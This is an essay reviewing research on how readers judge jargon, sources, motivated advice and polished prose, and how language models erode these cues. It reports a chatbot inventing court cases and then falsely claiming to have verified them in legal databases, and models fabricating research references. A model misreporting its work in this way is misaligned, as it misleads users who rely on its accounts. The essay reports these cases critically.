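Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to reconcile the conflicting results. They noticed that researchers who reported that jargon improved explanations had usually added it to a poor explanation and asked people how satisfying it was. Those who reported that jargon made explanations worse had usually substituted it for plain words in a fairly complete explanation and asked how comprehensible it was. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore varied these features systematically.

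One of their explanations covered why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular version was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." In the versions with jargon, charged leptons collide and release electromagnetic waves. A minimal explanation gave part of the mechanism, and a complete one described every step from the crushing to the light. Each type of explanation had its own experiment with more than 700 participants, who gave ratings from 1 to 7.

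| | Circular | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction, plain version** | 2.81 | 3.91 | 4.40 |
| Change when jargon is added | +0.68 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Change when jargon replaces plain words | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| **Comprehensibility, plain version** | 4.25 | 4.82 | 5.23 |
| Change when jargon is added | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Change when jargon replaces plain words | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

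Changes of 0.10 or less in the table are not statistically significant. Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, and it never made them easier to understand. It also didn't make a bad explanation as satisfying as a good one. A circular explanation with added jargon scored about 3.5 for satisfaction, less than a minimal explanation in plain words, although the two scores come from different groups of people.

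Silas and colleagues (2021) found a similar reversal with explanations of how COVID-19 vaccination works. Technical language made circular explanations seem better and good ones seem worse.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice when a circular explanation has something missing, but assume that jargon fills the gap. In a further experiment, participants rated how many gaps an explanation had, and adding jargon to a circular one made it seem to have fewer. This accounted statistically for part of the rise in satisfaction. Two more experiments used invented terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", and the reduction in perceived gaps accounted for the whole effect. Since "dryholysis" doesn't mean anything, participants can't have been more satisfied because the word taught them something.

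This may also be why technical terms made no difference in the 2015 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues. If a simple reference to a "visual area" already seems to readers to supply the missing mechanism, using the term "parietal lobe" would not make the explanation more convincing.

The technical answer about antibiotics replaces plain words with jargon and gives at least part of a mechanism, so it most resembles the minimal explanations. Laypeople should therefore find it slightly less satisfying than the plain answer and much harder to understand. The result would probably be different if the plain answer had been "Antibiotics shorten a cold because they help you get over it sooner." Changing the second half to "because they accelerate mucosal resolution" would still explain nothing, but readers might assume it explained something.

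### Judging the explanation, the author or the claim

The findings conflict partly because studies ask different questions, and Cruz and Lombrozo have tested this directly. When they replaced plain words with jargon in circular explanations, the same participants found the explanations more satisfying but harder to understand.

Findings about how readers judge the author are harder to reconcile. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the source seem more expert, whether the explanation was circular or complete. Oppenheimer found that long words made authors seem less intelligent. One possible reason is that any reader can tell that "utilise" could have been "use", but a layperson can't tell whether a chemist needed "acidogenesis". Another is that people may consider someone an expert without considering them intelligent. Both reasons are conjectures, because neither study compared needlessly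 long words with technical terms.

Satisfaction with an explanation is also different from belief in a claim. Cruz and Lombrozo asked "Why do scented candles cause bladder cancer?", which assumes that they do. The neuroscience experiments also presented the psychological findings as established. Readers in these studies could be impressed by an explanation without changing their minds about anything, but a patient reading about antibiotics has to decide whether they shorten colds.

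The meta-analysis of neuroscience experiments suggests that this difference matters. The effect was larger when researchers asked about satisfaction or a sense of understanding than when they asked how convincing something was or what verdict a juror would give. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. But it fits the results of Bullock, Scharrer and their colleagues, who asked about support for technologies and agreement with claims and found that plain language did better.

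People's existing beliefs may also matter. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) reported that neuroscience made studies seem better only when participants agreed with the conclusions. They had no comparison group that saw the studies without neuroscience, so the finding is uncertain. If it holds, a technical-sounding claim that antibiotics cure colds would do more to reassure the many people who already believe it than to persuade those who doubt it.

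In several of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to seek an expert's advice before deciding whether an explanation was true. So a technical text can make its author seem more expert while leaving the reader less willing to act on it alone. However, the researchers measured only what people said they would like to do, not what they actually did.

### Effort and expertise

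If people assume that jargon fills a gap in an explanation, they should notice the gap when they try to use the explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this by asking participants a follow-up question that only someone with the complete explanation could answer. Afterwards, the advantage that jargon gave to circular explanations shrank by about 0.4 points. In another experiment, participants had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points if these contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if they did not, which roughly halved the advantage of jargon. Of the good explanations written by participants who had read jargon, fewer than a quarter contained any of it.

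This is the strongest evidence that the benefit of jargon depends on readers not trying too hard to follow it, because the researchers changed what people did and measured the result. But some of the benefit remained after both exercises. People reading online are seldom asked follow-up questions, and Cruz and Lombrozo found the usual benefit from jargon when they presented circular explanations as social media posts.

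Cruz and Lombrozo also suspect that the effect depends on people assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. A reader who thinks an author is bluffing might see an unfamiliar term as a gap in the explanation rather than as something that fills one. Cruz and Lombrozo did not test this, but it would explain how the same words could impress one reader and irritate another.

There is more evidence on expertise, although it comes from comparing groups that may differ in other ways. Neuroscientists were unimpressed by irrelevant neuroscience in the 2008 study, people with technical degrees were unimpressed by Eriksson's equation, and Väth and colleagues found that the benefit of neuroscience declined with expertise. Expertise seems to protect people only in their own field, since Hopkins and colleagues (2019) found that scientists from other fields were still susceptible. A little training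 is not enough either, as students taking a neuroscience course in the 2008 study were more attracted to irrelevant neuroscience than novices were. An engineer with a cold may therefore be as easily persuaded as anyone else by the technical answer about antibiotics, and a student halfway through a biology course may be especially impressed by its mention of pathogen load.

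## How people normally judge a speaker's competence and motives

Most participants in the experiments on jargon knew little or nothing about who had written the explanations. In everyday life, people usually know something about a speaker and take it into account. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people need to do this because they depend on one another for most of what they know, and so risk picking up others' mistakes and lies. In their view, communication remains worthwhile despite this risk because humans have mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them.

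Older research suggests that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and only afterwards make these checks and possibly reject it.

### Whether belief comes first

In the seventeenth century, Descartes thought that a person can understand an idea without taking a view on it, then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea involves accepting it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it takes a further step. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two accounts to ways of labelling books in a library. Descartes's librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has assessed yet. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone reads and tags it.

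Both libraries end up equally well sorted if the librarians can finish their work, so someone has to interrupt them to tell the libraries apart. Gilbert and colleagues therefore showed 35 students statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which they presented as translations from Hopi, although the Hopi words were invented. The word "true" or "false" followed most of the statements. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as quickly as they could.

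In a later test, the students correctly identified 55% of the false statements when nothing had interrupted them, but only 35% when the tone had sounded. The interruption made almost no difference for true statements (55% and 58%). Spinoza's account predicts this pattern. The students were not simply guessing "true" when in doubt, because they were more likely to call statements they had never seen before false than true. But the evidence is limited, because each student saw only two interrupted false statements, and the increase in false statements mistaken for true ones, from 21% to 33%, narrowly missed statistical significance.

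In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone studied more serious decisions. Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder. Participants who had to watch for certain digits while reading proposed about 11 years in prison for the criminal whose crime sounded worse and about 6 for the other. Those who could concentrate proposed about 7 and 6 years.

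Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found in *The Power of the Truth Bias* that people can fail to reject false statements even when they aren't distracted. They recorded French versions of the crime reports in which a man and a woman took turns to speak, and told 74 students in Brussels which speaker was giving false information. Half of the students also had to count forms of the verb *avoir*. Counting made their memory worse in general, but it didn't make them more susceptible to the false statements. The standardised difference between their judgments of the two criminals was 0.48 with the counting task and 0.57 without it. Both groups mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse.

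A second experiment with coloured text had a similar result, but it is poor evidence that distraction makes no difference, because the distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the trials in the distraction task. Pressing one of the two keys at random would have produced a correct response about half the time, so they probably left many trials unanswered. However, the students without a second task were also swayed by statements they knew to be false, and this happened again in a third experiment with equal numbers of true and false statements.

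The bias mostly disappeared when Pantazi and colleagues presented the statements one by one, each with its own label, rather than as part of a story. They suspect that people understand and store a false statement, then lose track of the label or fail to use it. If so, the error happens after understanding, which is hard to reconcile with Spinoza's view. Ease of processing may also contribute, as in the experiments on repetition.

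Sperber and colleagues, and Hugo Mercier in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), also object to the statements used in Gilbert's experiments. Nobody knows anything about twyrins, so the students had nothing to check the statements against, and they would learn little from finding out that a twyrin is not a doctor. When Hasson and colleagues (2005) used statements that would be informative if false, such as that someone owns a television, interruptions no longer made people mistake false statements for true ones.

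Sperber and colleagues think that people check a statement as they understand it. To make sense of "antibiotics help you get over a cold faster", a reader has to recall some of what she knows about antibiotics and colds. If any of it conflicts with the sentence, she is likely to notice without looking for a conflict. In an experiment by Richter and colleagues (2009), people were slower to confirm that a word was correctly spelled when it completed a sentence they knew to be false, even though the task had nothing to do with whether the sentence was true. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, takes such findings to show that the check is automatic, but distinguishes noticing a conflict from acting on it. A reader may feel a moment's doubt and then defer to a confident author. According to Kubsch, no existing test measures how often this happens.

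People can check speakers in this way and still trust them a good deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can pass within inches of strangers without worrying because they keep track of where everyone is going and step aside if someone lurches towards them.

So people probably do not believe everything they understand, at least when they know something about the subject. The experiments by Gilbert, Pantazi and their colleagues are better evidence of a problem for people who know nothing about it. These people have only the label to protect them, and may not use it when they need it. Someone who has never heard that viruses cause colds, for example, can rely only on a friend's remark that the online shop's health pages are unreliable.

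### Competence, honesty and content

Listeners who are vigilant towards a source judge its competence and honesty, which correspond to the two parts of credibility, expertise and trustworthiness. When they are vigilant towards content, they judge how well the claim fits what they already believe and whether the arguments for it are good.

Children start to make these checks early. Most four-year-olds trust a person who has been right before, unless she contradicts what they have seen for themselves. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that even three-year-olds prefer to believe a kind informant over a mean one. Children did not understand that what a liar tells them is false until they were about four, and over the next two years they got better at recognising a lie from the speaker's intention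 to deceive. So children favour kind people before they understand deception, and adults may still confuse being pleasant with being honest.

Adults judge competence by qualifications, track records and how sure a speaker seems. Confidence is a useful cue only if people who are wrong tend to be less confident. Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people read testimony from witnesses who were either confident about everything or unsure about one detail. The confident witness seemed more credible at first. When that detail turned out to be wrong, the witness who had been unsure about it seemed more credible, since she had known the limits of her memory. People can therefore lose trust in an overconfident speaker, but only once they find out about the error.

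When a claim conflicts with what the listener believes, she has to weigh the source against the belief. Sperber and colleagues suggest that she will reject the claim if she has little confidence in the source, and revise the belief if she holds it loosely and the source is authoritative. If she holds the belief firmly and also trusts the source, she has to work out what else must change. A reader who vaguely remembers that antibiotics do nothing for colds might keep that belief after reading the shop's answer but abandon it after reading the same answer from the doctor. If the answer comes from a chatbot, she may have little idea how much weight to give it.

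### Trusted sources and fading memory

Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic experiment on how a text's source changes its effect. Students gave their opinions on four subjects, then read an article on each about five days later. One article discussed whether pharmacies should sell antihistamines without a prescription, and another discussed whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Every student read the same content, but the researchers attributed it to different sources. They told some students that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

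The researchers measured net change, the percentage of opinions that moved towards the article minus the percentage that moved away. This was 23% for the trustworthy sources and about 7% for the untrustworthy ones. Students remembered the facts equally well in both cases, so they had not simply ignored the sources they distrusted. The difference was very large for the article on submarines, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist had slightly more influence than *Fortune* magazine.

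Four weeks later, the advantage had gone. Agreement with the trustworthy sources had fallen by about 11 percentage points, and agreement with the untrustworthy ones had risen by about 7, a rise psychologists call the sleeper effect. The students apparently remembered the content of the articles, but the source had lost its influence. In a follow-up by Kelman and Hovland (1953), reminding people who the speaker was, three weeks after a talk, largely restored the original difference. This suggests that they still had some memory of the source but no longer thought of it when giving their opinion.

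Later researchers found it hard to reproduce the sleeper effect until Pratkanis and colleagues (1988) identified the conditions it requires. Across 17 experiments, the effect appeared reliably when people concentrated on the arguments first and learned only afterwards that they should distrust the source. If they knew about the source from the start, they seemed to discount the arguments while reading them, so less remained to persuade them later.

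Someone looking up antibiotics online can read the answer sceptically if she sees the shop's name first. If she sees the name only after finding the answer convincing, she may dismiss the answer at the time but half believe it a month later.

### Speaking against one's own interest

What a speaker stands to gain can matter more than respectability. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had students read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would be in his interest. When he argued for stronger courts, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

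Walster and Festinger (1962) let people listen to a conversation whose speakers either knew or did not know that others were listening. When the subject mattered to them personally, listeners were more influenced by speakers who seemed unaware of being heard. Someone who doesn't know she has an audience can hardly be trying to persuade it. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found that a speaker also seems more sincere when he says something his audience will dislike, such as criticising industrial pollution in front of business people.

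In each case, listeners ask why the speaker made the claim, and they trust it more when the obvious selfish reasons don't apply. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, review evidence that people also become less trusting when such reasons do apply. People find research less credible when they learn that a private company paid for it, and they see scientists who work as lobbyists as having less integrity and goodwill than publicly funded scientists.

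Most of this evidence concerns credibility and agreement, so it does not show that suspicion makes people more accurate. A study by Gierth and Bromme (2020) comes closer to showing this. They gave people misleading evidence from a scientist, and some participants interpreted it more accurately if they knew that he had ties to a lobby group.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

People learn to recognise persuasion from years of dealing with salespeople, advertisements and relatives. Friestad and Wright (1994) call this persuasion knowledge. In their model, someone facing a persuasion attempt also draws on what she knows about the subject and the persuader, and she can use one kind of knowledge to make up for a lack of another. A shopper who knows nothing about car engines may still recognise "another customer is coming to see it this afternoon" as a sales tactic.

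Friestad and Wright's main idea is that an action changes meaning when someone recognises it as a tactic. A compliment on a jacket is pleasant until the customer realises that the shop assistant wants to sell it. She may still buy the jacket. In the model, people pursue their own goals when others try to influence them, and going along with the attempt is sometimes the best way to do that.

Persuasion knowledge only helps if something brings it to mind. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied flattery from a shop assistant and found that people's suspicion depended on how obvious the motive was and whether they had attention to spare. A compliment seemed less sincere before a purchase than after it, when the assistant had nothing left to gain. Customers busy with the transaction were less suspicious than onlookers, unless the motive was very obvious.

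People who know how advertising works can still fail to recognise a disguised advertisement. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed people a sponsored article on a news website, and fewer than one in ten realised it was an advertisement, even though it was labelled. Those who did realise thought less of it.

Warning people in advance is a simple way to bring persuasion knowledge to mind. Freedman and Sears (1965) told teenagers they would hear a talk on why teenagers should not be allowed to drive. Those told ten minutes ahead were less persuaded than those told only as the talk began, presumably because they used the time to think of objections. Advance notice seems to matter less when the warning is that the speaker intends to change people's minds, perhaps because this makes people resist the speaker rather than prepare arguments about the subject.

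Wood and Quinn (2003) confirmed in a meta-analysis that forewarning people of a persuasive message generally makes them less persuaded once they have heard it. They also found that people sometimes move towards the message's position before hearing it, apparently because they would rather change their own minds than have someone else change them.

Forewarning usually lowers agreement, but this is an improvement only if the message is misleading. A doctor urging a patient to quit smoking intends to persuade, just as someone selling cigarettes does. Someone who resists every persuasive speaker equally, whether a salesperson, a doctor or a chatbot with a disclosed aim, will believe fewer truths as well as fewer falsehoods. To do better, they have to consider how likely each speaker is to mislead them.

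### How much motivated advice is worth

Oktar and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a listener could do this. Suppose that an adviser recommends an action *a*, such as buying a product. The action is worth $R_L(a)$ to the listener and $R_S(a)$ to the adviser, or speaker. The adviser cares about a mixture of the two:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

Here λ is the adviser's benevolence. At 1 she cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about herself. Previous models of this kind covered only speakers who were entirely cooperative or entirely hostile, and most advisers are neither.

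The adviser then considers how a naive listener would react to each thing she might say. Let π(*a* | *u*) be the probability that someone who takes the remark *u* at face value would choose *a*. The probability that the adviser makes the remark is

$$P(u) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\,\pi(a \mid u)\right)$$

where β describes how consistently she chooses the remark that serves her aims. A vigilant listener knows all this and reasons backwards. Given the remark, what she knows about the adviser's rewards and how benevolent she thinks the adviser is, she uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how good the action would be for her.

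The model predicts what statisticians call explaining away. If a window is wet, it has probably been raining, but rain is less likely if the sprinkler is on, since the sprinkler would explain the water. Likewise, if a friend praises a credit card, the card may well be good, but her praise is weaker evidence if she gets a $1,000 bonus for recommending it, since the bonus could explain the praise.

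A simpler case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being good. A well-meaning adviser judges it correctly 90% of the time and reports her opinion honestly. A self-interested adviser always praises it. The listener doesn't know which kind of adviser is speaking, but believes the adviser is well-meaning with probability *q*.

If the product is good, she will hear praise with probability 0.9*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 0.1*q*. If it is bad, she will hear praise with probability 0.1*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 0.9*q*. Since good and bad products are equally common, the probability that a praised product is good is

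$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{1-0.1q}{(1-0.1q)+(1-0.9q)} = \frac{1-0.1q}{2-q}$$

| Probability that the adviser is well-meaning | Probability that the product is good, after praise | Probability that the product is good, after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

When the adviser is probably well-meaning, praise raises the chance that the product is good from 0.50 to 0.83. When she is probably self-interested, praise raises it only to 0.54, because the listener would hear praise for 98% of good products and 82% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio of praise, the measure used earlier for cues, is 4.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

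Criticism is equally informative in every row, because only a well-meaning adviser would criticise the product. This may be why the criminal who argued for stronger courts was so persuasive. But the calculation assumes that self-interested advisers never criticise anything. A salesperson might disparage a cheap product so that customers trust her when she praises an expensive one.

Oktar and colleagues tested the model with 77 American adults, who imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card. The recommender would receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. As predicted, larger bonuses made participants think less of the card, and this effect was weaker when they considered the recommender more altruistic. When a stranger stood to gain a large bonus, participants rated the card below the neutral point of the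 scale. This differs from the worked case, where even an adviser who is certainly self-interested could not push the estimate below 0.5, because her praise would carry no information. Participants seem to have suspected that a large bonus signalled a bad card.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested the model on a larger scale and added scenarios about houses and medical prescriptions. In the first experiment, with 626 participants, the correlations between the model's predictions and average ratings ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. However, a rule of thumb that subtracts the adviser's incentive from her benevolence did about as well. Each explained roughly 32% of the variation in individual ratings.

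The second experiment, with 555 participants, separated the two explanations by making the listener benefit from the adviser's gain. In the credit card scenario, for example, the two would split the bonus. The rule of thumb still predicts that larger bonuses reduce trust, but participants trusted the recommendation more when the bonus was larger, as the Bayesian model predicts. The model's correlation with average ratings was 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the rule's correlations were negative.

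This is good evidence that people consider how an adviser's interests relate to their own, rather than becoming suspicious whenever money is involved. It is weaker evidence of how they behave in real life. The researchers told participants exactly what each adviser would earn and had each of them compare 16 combinations of adviser and incentive side by side. In the second experiment, they explained how the rewards were related and excluded 83 people who did not understand. A patient looking up a cold remedy has to find out for herself that somebody is making money from the answer, and may not think to ask.

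### Where the checks fail

People are poor at recognising lies from how a speaker behaves. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled studies with more than 24,000 participants, who correctly classified statements as lies or truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they were too inclined to believe what they heard. Mercier argues that this matters less than it seems to, because people outside the laboratory can also consider what they know about the speaker's motives and whether the story is plausible. These checks help little when the speaker is a stranger whose story is plausible and whose motives are hidden.

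People can also mistake an impressive manner for competence. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor to give a lecture on "mathematical game theory as applied to physician education". They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, gave him impressive credentials, and coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and humour. Most of the 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and others who saw the lecture, live or on video, responded favourably. The experiment had no comparison group, and it measured what the audience thought of the lecture, not what they came to believe. But their vigilance towards both the source and the content seems to have failed, even though they were educated and some had relevant training.

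People sometimes have the information they need about a speaker's motives but make too little use of it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate how much money was in a jar of coins that they could see only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Only some of the advisers paid for high estimates had to tell the students about this incentive.

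Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed, suggesting about $24 on average, compared with about $20 when it was not. The students discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were higher and further from the truth than without disclosure. As a result, they earned less and the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers exaggerated more partly to compensate for the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

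A listener who knows that an adviser is biased knows which way to adjust, but not how far, and this was part of the students' problem. In the worked case, the listener knew that a self-interested adviser praises everything and could calculate how much weight to give the praise. The students did not know how much the bias had changed the advice, and they could not see the jar well enough to work it out.

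Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest had less confidence in the advice but felt more pressure to take it. Refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, and they may also have felt obliged to help her earn her reward. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when they could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient whose doctor mentions a financial interest in a drug may therefore accept a prescription she doubts she needs.

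## What good prose used to show about its author, and what it shows now

Readers who know nothing about an author's qualifications or motives often have only the writing to go on. Until recently it was a fairly good guide, because explaining a technical subject in clear, correct prose usually took knowledge and time. Now anyone with a language model can produce such prose in seconds, whether or not they understand it.

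### Learning to trust print

People seem to start trusting text at about the time they learn to read. In *Take It as Read* (Einav, Robinson and Fox, 2013), young children heard two informants give conflicting names for something unfamiliar. One read the name from a printed text and the other only said it. Children who had begun to read tended to accept the printed name, while those who couldn't read yet showed no such preference. So seeing adults consult books is probably not enough to produce the trust, although early readers may differ from other children in more than their reading.

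The habit serves a six-year-old well, because an editor and a publisher have usually approved a classroom book and a teacher has chosen it, even if the child doesn't know this. The web weakened that protection long before language models did, by letting anyone publish. But someone who wanted to publish a convincing page about antibiotics still had to be able to write one.

### What polish is worth as evidence

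The economist Michael Spence (1973) explained how an act can be evidence of ability even if it is useless in itself, as long as it takes able people less effort than others. Suppose that a polished article about colds brings its author $200 in sales or reputation. A pharmacist can write it in two hours, while someone without training needs twenty, most of them for background reading. If both value their time at $25 an hour, the article costs the pharmacist $50 and the other author $500, so only the pharmacist has a reason to write it. Readers can then infer that the author has training, even if they can't judge the article's claims about colds.

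A language model cuts both costs to a few dollars, and both authors now find the article worth producing.

Real signals are noisier than this. Suppose half of all authors are competent, and 80% of the competent ones and 20% of the incompetent can produce a polished technical text. The likelihood ratio is 4, as in the earlier example of medical terms, so polish raises the probability of competence from 0.50 to 0.80. Now suppose language models raise those rates to 95% and 90%. Of 200 authors, 95 competent and 90 incompetent ones can then produce polished text, so polish raises the probability of competence only to 95/185, or about 0.51.

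| | Without a language model | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Competent authors who produce polished text | 80% | 95% |
| Incompetent authors who produce polished text | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of polish | 4 | 1.06 |
| Probability of competence, polished text | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Probability of competence, unpolished text | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A reader who hasn't noticed the change will still be 80% confident that a polished text has a competent author, although only about half of polished texts now do. Clumsy prose is weaker evidence of incompetence than before, and only 15 of the 200 texts are clumsy, down from 100.

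Nobody has measured these rates, and the result depends heavily on how many incompetent authors use the tool. If only 40% of incompetent authors produced polished text, polish would still raise the probability of competence to 70%. Easier writing may also change who writes. If incompetent authors published so much more that they accounted for two-thirds of all texts, only about 35% of polished texts would have a competent author.

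The calculation is about authors, but a text can be accurate even if the person who publishes it is not competent, because the model may have got the facts right. When a chatbot answers a question directly, there is no human author to assess, and the reader needs to know how often the chatbot's answers are correct. If 95% of them are, the reader can be 95% confident in a polished answer. But the reader would have to learn that rate from the chatbot's record, because a chatbot that was right 60% of the time could write equally well.

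### Intelligible text and rational sources

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave a different reason for trusting what we read, which doesn't depend on how often authors are competent. In *Content Preservation* (1993), he argued that a person is entitled to accept a claim that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that producing an intelligible claim normally requires the ability to reason, so an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Since reason is a guide to truth, he concluded, there is some presumption that the message is true, even before the reader knows anything about who sent it.

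The start of this argument may not hold for language models. They produce intelligible sentences by predicting tokens, and philosophers disagree about whether this involves any reasoning. If it doesn't, a reader can understand a sentence that has no rational source. It is also unclear whether anyone has presented the sentence as true. A person who writes that antibiotics shorten colds has made a claim and can be blamed for it, but a chatbot may not assert anything in this sense.

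The people who wrote the text a model learned from vouched for their own sentences, not for the new ones the model builds from them. This answers a possible defense of Burge, that the model learned from text written by rational people. For example, ChatGPT has produced the claim that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, which probably no art historian ever made.

A better defence is that Burge described only a default. Learning that a machine wrote a text may be a good enough reason to set the default aside, as learning that a speaker is joking would be. This saves the principle but makes it less useful to readers who can't tell which texts are machine-written. Even if language models do reason, developers train them partly to produce answers that people approve of, so their reasoning may not be aimed at truth in the way Burge's argument requires.

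### Writing like an expert

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus considers how people decide whether to believe what they read online. One method is to ask whether the author writes like someone who knows the subject, which Magnus calls "plausibility of style". A reader who can't follow the details of particle physics may still recognise that an article sounds as if a physicist wrote it, and take this as some reason to believe it.

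Magnus explains why this works using a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. Interactional expertise is command of a field's language, and contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work. Some well-read amateurs and science journalists have the first without the second. But people who spend years learning to talk like physicists tend to pick up some physics, so the two usually go together to some extent.

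Chatbots break this link because they are trained to produce text that resembles what experts write. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented, complete with quotations. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult. The lawyers presumably knew what a citation should look like, and these looked right. Chatbots also invent scientific references. Kubsch cites a 2026 check of research proposals that an advanced model had drafted without access to the literature. The model had fabricated 44.5% of the references.

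Magnus also makes the stronger and more controversial claim that a chatbot has a model only of discourse, not of the world, so it can't be concerned with truth. He discusses one piece of contrary evidence, a small model that learned to represent the state of the board after training on records of Othello games, but he doubts that we can infer much about chatbots from it. The argument about style doesn't depend on this claim, because style stops being useful to readers once a model's false answers sound as expert as its true ones.

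A coherent explanation is another traditional sign of expertise, because people usually assume that someone who can explain why a method works understands it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested this assumption on language models with two technical tasks. When asked to make a computer program run faster, the models often chose changes that worked but gave the wrong reason for them. When asked to adjust the settings used to train another model, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both tasks, yet the rates of successful action and correct explanation differed by about 30 percentage points in each, in opposite directions. The tasks are narrow and the combined difference is imprecise (61 points, 95% confidence interval 33 to 91), so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to medical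 advice.

### Honest non-signals

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that chatbots may get past people's epistemic vigilance without deceiving them. In Maynard's version of Sperber and colleagues' theory, people look for reasons to doubt what others tell them, not reasons to trust it, so they provisionally accept any message that doesn't make them suspicious.

His next premise is that people developed these checks by dealing with other people, partly through evolution and partly through experience. Someone who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually thought about it, and someone who patiently helps a stranger is giving up time, which suggests goodwill. Fluency and patience are informative because they take thought or time, as in Spence's account.

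Maynard then observes that chatbots have many of the same features. Their prose is fluent, their answers address the user's question, and they have no commission to earn. Unlike a fake medical degree, which is a false signal, a chatbot's fluency is real, but it takes the system almost no effort and doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Maynard calls features like this "honest non-signals": honest because the system really has them, and non-signals because they don't carry the information they would carry in a person.

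This argument is most convincing for fluency and least convincing for disinterest. A chatbot may have no interests of its own, but the company that runs it does, as Maynard acknowledges. If the online shop that sells antibiotics put a chatbot on its website, customers would have an ordinary reason to be suspicious, because the shop profits from what they buy.

The argument also has to explain why people don't discount a chatbot's fluency, since they readily ignore claims that anyone could make. Few shoppers are impressed when an advertiser calls a product the best. Maynard answers that people can see an advertiser's boast took little effort, whereas a page of technical prose looks as though it took work. The advertiser also obviously wants a sale and makes the same boast to everyone, while the chatbot responds to each user's question. Whether people respond this way is an empirical question,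 and tests of how the lack of an obvious motive affects them address part of it.

If every premise holds, people will believe chatbots more than they should, even though nobody has lied to them and their vigilance is working as it always did. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis and says nobody has tested it directly. He suggests, even more tentatively, that sophisticated users might be especially vulnerable because they use chatbots more, trust themselves to notice errors and are better at finding reasons for what they have come to believe.

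Kubsch reaches a similar conclusion, but emphasises the penalty for misusing the cues rather than the effort of producing them, which is Maynard's focus. A confident human expert has a reputation to lose, has interests that others can take into account, and suffers over time if her confidence turns out to be misplaced. Training a model on people's preferences produces the confident manner without these consequences. Kubsch uses this to answer Mercier's argument that people are hard to fool. He agrees, as long as the speakers are human and misusing the cues still has consequences.

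Kubsch also thinks that when a text has no human author, readers imagine a speaker from its register and apparent confidence, based on their own idea of an expert. They then judge that speaker instead of the claim. Someone who thinks of science as certain and technical will imagine an authority she has no standing to question. Someone whose community has suffered at the hands of scientists may imagine a person to distrust, and reject a correct answer because it sounds scientific.

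What might help depends on which version is right. Fluent prose is unlikely to become hard to produce again. But if the cues were informative because writers were accountable, some accountability could return, for example if companies were liable for what their medical chatbots tell patients. Liability would make confident answers more trustworthy only if companies then made their chatbots express less confidence in answers that were likely to be wrong.

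### Whether readers can relearn the cue

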